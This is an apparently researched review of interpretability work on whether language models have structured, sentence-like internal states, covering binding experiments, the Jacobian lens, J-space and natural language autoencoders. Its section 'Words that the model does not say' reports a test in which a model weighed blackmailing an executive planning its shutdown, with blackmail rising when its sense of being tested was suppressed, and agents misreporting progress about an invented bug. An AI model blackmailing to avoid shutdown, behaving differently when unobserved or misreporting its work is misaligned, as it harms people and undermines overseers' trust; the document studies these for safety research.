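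### The premises that language models put under pressure

Fodor argued in 1975 that a child needs an inner language before learning a natural one, because learning a word means testing hypotheses about its meaning, and the child needs a language to frame those hypotheses in. According to *Language and Thought* (2025), language models prove that a system can learn to reason in natural language without having a language of thought first. This seems right about the order, but it leaves open whether the model acquires something like a language of thought during training.

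The premise that thought is systematic holds only partly for networks. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, in which networks trained on sentences that used "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. Chalmers (2025) discusses a similar gap in stored facts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers edited the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and it then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", whereas a person who believed the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences.

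The evidence from logic is more favourable. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that language models matched how people learn such rules better than symbolic models with built-in logical concepts did. But this evidence is about behaviour, and a system can behave logically without having sentence-like internal states.

Language models make it hardest to choose between premises 3 and 4, because a network might develop recoverable structure in training and use it without running a symbolic program. Whether any network does this depends on what is in its activations.

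### Replacing activations with an equation

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested this. They chose a set of fillers and roles, then trained an equation of Smolensky's form to approximate a network's activations. The equation adds up the bound pairs, then mixes the resulting numbers with one more linear transformation. They then replaced the network's activations with the equation's output and checked whether the network could still do its task.

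Their simplest networks reversed lists of letters. An equation that gave each letter's position, counted from both ends, reproduced the correct output at least 99.98 per cent of the time in each of ten networks. An equation that listed the letters without their positions did badly. But it worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on their original order. The networks seem to have kept the order only when the task required it.

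The same method worked on GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. In six tasks, including arithmetic, running short pieces of code and turning active sentences into passive ones, the researchers replaced the model's activations for the input at every layer. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its usual level when they used roles suited to each task, such as "adjective describing the object".

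They also edited single parts. When GPT-OSS read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" bound to the object and added the vector for "polite" bound to the subject. The model should then behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists", and it did in 98 per cent of cases of this type. Moving a relative clause worked in about 96 per cent of cases, and moving a prepositional phrase in 89 per cent. The average over 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent.

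This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin, because it shows that a part can affect what the model does even if it can only be recovered from the activation. The bound pair "polite, object" never appears in the activation on its own, but it makes a definite contribution to the sum, and changing that contribution changes the model's behavior.

The researchers also tested role-filler independence. They left certain combinations out when they fitted the equation, such as every list with C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network stored each combination as a separate item, the equation would do no better than chance at determining which unfamiliar item went where, which is one in six for three items. It did much better than chance for nearly every network, and for GPT-OSS in every task except arithmetic.

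These results support a grammar of sorts, but it has important limits. One is that it is spread over many activations. When the researchers edited only the activations at the word being changed, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but moving it to another position worked much less well. Someone who translated a single activation could therefore miss much of the sentence's structure.

It is also unclear how far the roles are grammatical. McCoy and colleagues studied seven language models' activations at the full stop, which hold much of the information in the preceding sentence. Roles for word order, such as "third word from the start", fitted these activations better than roles for syntax, such as "subject". But in the GPT-OSS tasks, roles for sentence structure did better than roles for word order.

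Finally, the researchers supplied the roles themselves and used sentences built from templates. They do not claim that networks calculate tensor products, and several other binding schemes would pass the same test. The attention block could perform a similar kind of binding in a different way. *Attention as Binding* (2025) proposes treating the vectors used for matching as roles, the vectors passed on as fillers, and the attention weights as the strength of the binding.

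McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are approximately symbolic. They trained a separate decoder to rebuild complex sentences from the full stop's activation in GPT-OSS. At the middle layer, it rebuilt 71 per cent of the sentences exactly from the real activations and 96 per cent from the equation's version of them, although it had been trained only on the real ones. The equation apparently follows a pattern that the model follows less exactly.

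### Several ways to bind

A language normally marks who did what in the same way throughout a text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that language models do not. In one example, a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the model has to say what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first.

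The new answer shows what the copied activation contained. The model should now answer "jam" if the activation held a position ("the second pair"), "ale" if it held the name "Ann", and "pie" if it held a pointer to the word "pie".

The models used all three mechanisms, in proportions that depended on an item's place in the list. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups of items, position decided the answer near the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. A formula that mixed the three mechanisms predicted this model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every answer as equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models. A translator who knew only one of these mechanisms would therefore misread many activations.

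Training also affects whether a model binds names to attributes at all. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on strings such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". One known solution is to give each name and its attribute a shared tag. Li and Webb swapped the tags inside the network and counted how often the answer switched as predicted. It switched in 100 per cent of cases when any token could fill any role. The rate fell to 44 per cent when a token's identity revealed its role, and to 23 per cent when the vocabulary had only five tokens.

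In a related task, networks had to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. The rate fell from 98 per cent to nearly zero when a token's role could be guessed from the token itself, while accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed close to perfect. A network can therefore give the right answers with or without the structure. But networks with a small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' usual roles, because they had learned which token usually went where.

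Li and Webb also trained a plain network with no attention block and no built-in mechanism for binding, and the swap worked every time in both tasks. This result counts against the idea that a network must have a symbolic design to acquire structure, although the tasks were very simple.

Changes over time are harder for models to represent. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used stories in which someone puts objects into numbered boxes, moves them and takes them out. A symbolic program would update its record of the boxes after each step. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the end of the story correctly located its objects less than 30 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box that the question asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.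 The model seems to gather the relevant information only after the question appears.

The models handle removal even less grammatically. In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the removal applies to one object in one box, but the models attach a tag to the jar that makes them less likely to name it for any box. This should cause errors when, for example, another box still contains a jar. Tang and colleagues confirmed several kinds of error expected from the tag, and partly corrected them by cancelling it.

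### Structure that a model holds and structure that it uses

A list of employees that names each person's manager represents a hierarchy, but the list itself is flat. The philosophy paper *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) cites a similar view of language models, that they represent structure but probably don't use structured representations. Probes can't settle this, since they show only that the structure can be decoded from the activations.

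*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained on nested brackets, and then on sentences in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Probes could decode the nested structure from the models' activations, but the models did not need it to do the task. For agreement, they needed only a single attention link from the verb to its subject. Blocking that link cut accuracy from about 99 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is chance, in three of four training runs.

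Large models may also rely on such shortcuts, using several specific patterns for agreement instead of one general rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that their agreement errors depend on the construction.

The successful edits in GPT-OSS show that this account is incomplete. Li and Webb's results suggest that both findings could be true because networks learn to bind words to roles when there is no easier way to fit their training data, but often learn the easier way when one exists.

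This matters for methods that put activations into words, because they may read a part of the activation that lacks the bindings. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, studied J-space, the part of an activation that can be built from a few directions, each tied to a token that the model is disposed to output. They gave three models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and trained probes to identify who acted on whom. The probes were right about 98 per cent of the time when they used the full residual stream, but 57 to 59 per cent of the time when they used J-space, slightly less often than when they used a random part of the same size. Someone reading J-space might learn that the sentence concerns a doctor, a nurse and a treatment, but not who treated whom.

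Even the 98 per cent figure doesn't establish a general role of "agent". A probe trained on two pairs of words and tested on a third did worse than chance at the same position. The researchers attribute this to the set-up of the probe, but the result still weakens the evidence for a reusable role.

Their interventions were less conclusive. Pushing activations along a role direction changed the binding no more than control pushes did, but in all three models the editing method failed a check of whether it was strong enough. In one model, removing the ten most active J-space directions at the word for the person cut accuracy from 99 to 74 per cent, while removing random directions did almost no damage specific to binding. J-space therefore plays some part in binding in at least one model, even though the probes could barely decode roles from it.

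### Reading propositions without finding sentences

Dawlah and colleagues point out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. Chalmers similarly points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He therefore argues that interpretability should aim for propositions, which can be true or false, as well as concepts.

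An interpretation of a system should also identify the system's attitude to each proposition. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Chalmers calls this programme propositional interpretability and its central challenge "thought logging", or recording a system's most relevant attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

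No current method comes close to a full log. Sparse autoencoders mostly yield concepts. A method by Feng and colleagues comes closer for simple texts about where people live. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third tests which name is bound to which country, so the output can be a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers have to choose the concept types and the relation in advance, and the method does not distinguish a belief from a goal or a supposition.

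Chalmers says explicitly that his programme doesn't need a language of thought. One of his examples is a thermostat, which has no word-like parts but can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. His programme also includes map-like states, such as a mouse's representation of places. A map's content can be given as the set of all possible situations in which the map would be accurate, without dividing that content into words.

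A model could fail every test for a grammar and still have a goal that an English sentence reports correctly, because Chalmers's programme assigns content by what a state does. The programme takes up a project of the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and working out from these what Karl believes, wants and means. Theories of how to do this usually appeal to the information a state carries and how the system uses it. Probes provide evidence of the information and interventions provide evidence of the use, and neither requires the state to have the form of a sentence.

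A log of activations would still leave out some of a network's attitudes. Chalmers distinguishes active attitudes, which a network encodes in its activations, from inactive ones, which it encodes in its weights. A model may have learned that Paris is the capital of France, but this need not show up in its activations while it is writing about football. It may also be impossible to list every attitude, in which case a log would have to select among them. A system that believes one claim arguably also believes that either this claim or any other is true, which would give it infinitely many beliefs.

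The programme depends on someone being able to state the content. Chalmers accepts that some propositions may be impossible to express in human language or in any language the system has. He suggests that a log might then need new notation to capture them, perhaps imperfectly.

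## The part of a model's state that is ready to be put into words

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to find content that they can describe. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked instead for content that a model is disposed to put into words. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

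### How the Jacobian lens works

A small change to the activation at one layer and position passes through the later layers and alters the final vector at that position. Through the attention blocks, it also alters the final vectors at later positions. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, so a grid of numbers called the Jacobian matrix can record it. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final vector changes with one number in the activation.

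A grid from a single text mixes what a concept generally disposes the model to say with what the model happens to be doing with the concept in that text. To isolate the general disposition, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the grids over 1,000 passages, and over every pairing of a position *t* with itself or a later position *t′*. This gives one matrix *J* for each layer:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t′*) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*)

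Multiplying an activation *h* by *J* estimates its average effect on the final vectors. The lens then treats the result as the model treats a real final vector. It rescales the numbers (norm), multiplies them by the unembedding matrix *U* and applies the softmax function:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Suppose a model's activations each have two numbers and its vocabulary has two tokens, "spider" and "eight". Raising the first number at a middle layer by 0.01 raises only the second number at the final layer, by 0.02. Raising the second number at the middle layer by 0.01 raises only the first number at the final layer, by 0.01. *J* then turns the activation (1, 3) into (3, 2). If *U* scores "spider" by the first final-layer number and "eight" by the second, "spider" gets 3 and "eight" gets 2, so the lens lists "spider" first.

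Multiplying *U* by *J* in advance gives one direction in activation space for each token. In the example, the direction for "spider" is (0, 1), because only the second number of the activation raises its score, and the direction for "eight" is (2, 0).

The logit lens, an older technique, applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer, which amounts to leaving out *J*. In the example, it would give "spider" 1 and "eight" 3, reversing their order. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true near the end of the network and less true earlier.

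On a prompt where the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but in the lower 58 per cent of the network it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final prediction, showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way up. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an advantage because they wanted to see the steps before the answer.

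Part of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting later outputs, as Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although that word is unlikely to come next and more likely to come later. Versions of the J-lens that count only the present position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the tests.

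### From token directions to J-space

A model has more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of the token directions can usually rebuild any activation. To pick out a smaller part, Gurnee and colleagues restrict the mixtures to positive amounts of a few directions, usually 25 at most. J-space is the set of points these mixtures can reach.

Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate the effect of the limit. Combinations of two arrows can reach every point in the plane, but one arrow at a time can reach only the points on three lines running out from the centre. An activation of length 1 that points midway between two arrows is 60 degrees from each, so the nearest reachable point is 0.5 along either of them. The J-space part of this activation therefore has a quarter of its squared length, and the other three-quarters lie outside J-space.

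Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because, at a typical position, about 25 token directions improve the reconstruction more than random directions do. With 25 directions, J-space never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance of the activations beyond what random directions explained.

The lists are also useful only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way up the network. In the first third they are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show the next token.

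### A small part with a large effect

To find out what this small part does, Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each of several concepts. They asked the model to talk about the concept, recorded the activation just before its answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part, built from 16 token directions, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance.

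The researchers then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. If it was about to say "soccer", they might replace soccer with rugby inside the model. A trial succeeded if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. Swapping the J-space parts succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, swapping the remainders in 5 per cent, and swapping the plain token directions in 88 per cent. All the changes were the same size, so size cannot explain why the J-space swaps succeeded more often than the remainder swaps. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space values fixed, swapping the remainders had no effect.

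This result follows partly from the method. The lens selects directions that make the model output certain tokens, so pushing along them should change its output. A harder test uses a concept that the model needs for its answer but never outputs. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

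For 90 prompts of this kind, the researchers used a probe rather than the J-lens to locate the unspoken concept. The part of the probe in J-space held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance. Swapping this part gave the expected new answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held J-space fixed.

Swaps of the unspoken concept ("spider") took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer ("eight"). This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction works only because it already contains some of "eight". Nanda finds the overall case convincing and replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken concept, so the evidence on this point is less clear there.

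One direction can also serve several tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words produced the expected answer, rising to 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or its number concepts may not line up with the tokens for numbers.

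J-space can have these effects despite its small share of the variance because variance measures how widely values spread, not how much information they carry. Suppose one number in an activation is either 3 or −3 and another is either 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The larger number accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, but each carries one bit of information. If later layers use only the smaller number, it alone determines the output. So J-space's share of under 10 per cent of the variance doesn't show that it holds less than 10 per cent of the information, or that it is unimportant.

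### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed J-space and found that the other 90 per cent matters too. They removed the ten most active token directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens that the model was likely to output next, so that they would disrupt its reasoning and not just its choice of words.

Even under the heaviest suppression, the model did about as well as usual at classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, and it did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, presumably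 because the steps were then on the page.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve J-space. The tests only partly support this, because suppressing J-space also pushed the model below Haiku's level on TriviaQA, where it had to produce answers to general-knowledge questions. Recognising a fact in a list may need less of J-space than producing it.

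Another experiment tested several tasks that all involved the language of a passage. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence in J-space doesn't show that the task depends on it.

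### What a model can report and what an observer can describe

Models also use information that does not appear in J-space. In one test, the model read the same past-tense passage after one of two questions. One asked for the next word, which had to fit the tense, and the other asked when the events took place. The word "past" appeared in the lens only after the question about time, although the model used the right tense either way.

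The lens may have missed the tense when the model was predicting the next word, so Gurnee and colleagues checked that tense can be present outside J-space. They built a probe for tense and removed the probe's J-space part. Real past-tense sentences moved this probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Asking the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past raised "past" in the list but hardly moved the probe.

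The character count that models use to break lines behaves similarly. When a model was continuing a text, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed an answer from 46 to 65.

In both cases, an observer can say in English what the model is using, for example that the passage is in the past tense. Similarly, a doctor can tell a patient that his blood pressure is 150 over 90 even though the patient can't feel it. J-space concerns what the model is ready to report at a given moment, and someone with the right instruments can put more than that into words.

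Sparse-autoencoder features support the same conclusion. Excluding features that mainly promote the next token, at most about 15 per cent aligned well with J-space. Those outside it included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and one for section headings in academic papers. The researchers named both easily, although the model has no obvious reason to talk about either.

What a model is ready to put into words also depends on the question. Asking about tense or line length brings the answer into J-space, so a list of J-space's contents made beforehand includes only part of what the model could report if asked.

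A model's report of its own state can also be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. An observer who traces the calculation may describe it better than the model can.

The lens sometimes gives lists that nobody can make sense of. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these lists reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise.

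### Words that the model does not say

A model may be ready to say something and still not say it. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, "fake", "fictional" and "leverage" appeared in the lens. When the researchers suppressed a group of directions for words such as "fake", "test" and "simulation", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The directions for these words therefore helped keep the model from blackmail, although it still refused in most runs after they were suppressed.

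If a model reasons with things it is disposed to say, changing what it would say should change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted tasks with a request to reflect and trained the model only on its replies, which discussed ethical principles. Then they tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing 176 token directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22.

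On a second test of deception, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppression brought it back only to 0.23, so some of the improvement apparently doesn't depend on the chosen words.

### Whether J-space is one thing

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all access. Gurnee and colleagues claim that J-space plays a similar functional role, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

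Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They see a close match in how J-space supports both report and flexible reasoning, but they also list differences. A brain keeps information in its workspace by passing signals in loops, whereas a transformer passes them through its layers once for each token. The 25 active directions in J-space also seem like a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory.

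The number of directions probably overstates the number of ideas. When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six of the words appeared in the lens at a time across all the useful layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared, including animals the list had not reached yet.

Dehaene and Naccache also note that J-space activity is "spiky", with a few tokens scoring far above the rest. They would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they believe human conscious thought similarly relies on a kind of language of thought. But a model that has to choose one token needs a few high scores in any case, so the spikes may reflect the form of its output more than the form of its reasoning.

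In the same *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. The lens finds directions that affect later tokens, so it would find both those that help with arithmetic and those that help with stories, even if they were influential for separate reasons.

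They also doubt that tokens are the right units. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may have separate directions in J-space, while the model reasons with a single concept of a dog. The model may also have concepts that no token stands for, such as a sheepdog, or a dog as the one performing an action. If so, J-space only approximates the representations that matter, and estimates of how much those representations hold could be too low.

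### Concepts longer than one token

Gurnee and colleagues agree that the restriction to single tokens is serious. In the email test, the plan to blackmail shows up as "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of a longer word. They developed two extensions.

The template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would appear. Averaging the model's activations at the ends of these passages, and correcting for what they share with the other words' passages, gives a direction for the whole word. The lens can therefore show "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full. When the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed its answer from Russian to German.

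On 126 prompts whose unspoken concept was one to four tokens long, the template lens did about equally well at every length, while the J-lens did much worse on longer concepts. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

A longer vocabulary still doesn't show how the concepts fit together, which is the gap Dawlah and colleagues found in J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that J-space has structure that their lens can't detect. They also gave an AI investigator the lens's lists and asked it to judge 18 claims about what a model was representing. In one case, a model had been told that only even numbers earned a reward. It was then asked for an odd number and answered 42. The lists contained "reward" and "rejection", but the investigator could not tell from them whether the model had registered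 that its answer met a hidden goal.

The second extension, the oracle lens, produces phrases. One model proposes a few short phrases for an activation, a second turns each phrase into a direction, and a positively weighted sum of these directions must match the activation as closely as possible. When a user described taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic", whereas the J-lens would give only separate words.

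In Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens accounted for an average of 31 per cent of the variance, after a rescaling that stops the most variable directions from dominating. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent for J-space. The researchers fixed the second model before training the first, so the two could not develop a private code. They suspect this makes invented details less likely than in natural language autoencoders, whose two models are trained together, but the oracle lens also recovers considerably less of the activation than those autoencoders do.

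## How text is produced from activations and how much survives

Lenses give a reader words or short phrases and leave the reader to work out how they fit together, while verbalisers produce whole sentences. Most verbalisers work in roughly the same way. Researchers put an activation into a language model where the model would normally receive a word, and let it write about the activation. The methods differ mainly in how the model learns to do this.

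### Asking a model about an activation

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. They inject an activation into a model's own processing and let the model describe it (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). For example, a researcher might write a prompt that asks for the meaning of "X", then replace the vector at "X" with the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think models can do this to some extent without training for it, but that training on examples is much more effective.

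LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations, using questions the researchers can already answer. In one example, a user tells an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The researchers take activations from this conversation, ask the model how the assistant engages the user, and train it to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes.

Activation oracles extend this training to other tasks, such as yes-or-no classification and predicting nearby tokens. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the exact rule for inserting the activation. If *r* is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder after its second layer, and *h* is the activation, the oracle continues with

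*r* + ‖*r*‖ · *h* / ‖*h*‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. If *r* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *h* is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An *h* of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its size.

Asking a specific question is convenient, but the question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle invented an unrelated reason about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question moved their scores by about 10 per cent in either direction.

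*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post, reports that an oracle could barely predict which of two answers a model was about to give. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On arithmetic, it made up numbers regardless of the problem. However, it predicted the tokens before and after an activation better than a language model given only the same text, so it did extract some information from the activations.

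Supervised training is also limited to questions that researchers know how to answer, and an auditor may not know what to ask.

### Training on a round trip

In 2026, Slava Chalnev, an independent researcher, and Fraser-Taliente's team separately trained one model to turn an activation into text and a second to turn the text back into an activation. Training rewards the models when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. Nobody has to know in advance what the activation means, just as someone who reads no French can check a French translation of an English letter by having a second translator put it back into English. Chalnev called the result a cycle-consistent activation oracle, and Fraser-Taliente's team called theirs a natural language autoencoder.

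The natural language autoencoder's verbaliser has the same architecture as the model under study. Its prompt is an instruction to write four or five snippets of text that describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token. The verbaliser receives neither the original text nor the model's reply.

The reconstructor is also a copy of the model, but it keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. If *h* is the original activation and *z* is the description, then the training loss and the FVE, the same measure as for sparse autoencoders, are:

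loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²

The researchers first scale all activations to length 1. If always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The verbaliser and reconstructor start as copies of the model, and an unmodified copy writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbaliser to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives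 an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The verbaliser thus starts by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, which Claude makes from the text without seeing any activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how long such a bias lasts by adding the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Later training removed the sentence from all descriptions in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and, since it never varied, gave the reconstructor no information.

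That later training uses reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. If the squared errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first description more likely and the third less likely, while the reconstructor learns from all three. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its warm start. Without the warm start, some early runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose.

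The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Descriptions are also limited to fewer than 500 tokens. Without a limit, the verbaliser could try to recite the entire input, and the reconstructor, a copy of the original model, could process it and arrive at nearly the same activation. The researchers trained on activations from texts longer than the limit, so a complete copy would not fit, but the verbaliser still quotes some sentences word for word. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each activation requires up to 500 tokens of new text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a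 transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens.

### Editing the text to change the model

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, using a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and descriptions of the activation at the line break already mention a rabbit.

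The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted the first result from the second. This gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength α:

*h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

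This result is stronger evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbaliser. Someone who had never seen the activation could write one text about a rabbit and another about a mouse, and the difference between the reconstructions of the two texts might steer the model just as well. The edited text also contained the word that the model went on to write.

A second experiment avoids the latter problem. It used a prompt like the earlier one that asks for an odd number while rewarding even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, although the edit contained no instruction to write an odd number. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers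 could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Editing the text can also show whether the two models have developed a private code, in which the text carries information that the reconstructor uses but a human reader wouldn't see. Rewriting the text should break a code that depends on exact wording or order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they removed contradictory statements or compressed the text to two or three sentences, but these edits also remove information.

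To check for a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor, Denamganaï gave the verbaliser's descriptions to a reconstructor that had not been trained with it. For an autoencoder built for Qwen2.5-7B, the new reconstructor did no worse than the original. For one built for Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, so training had apparently produced some conventions specific to that pair.

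### How much of the text is false

Verbalisers often confabulate, writing fluent, specific statements that are false. Researchers can measure this by checking a description's claims against the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Zhang and Turner report that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes held up, compared with 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details.

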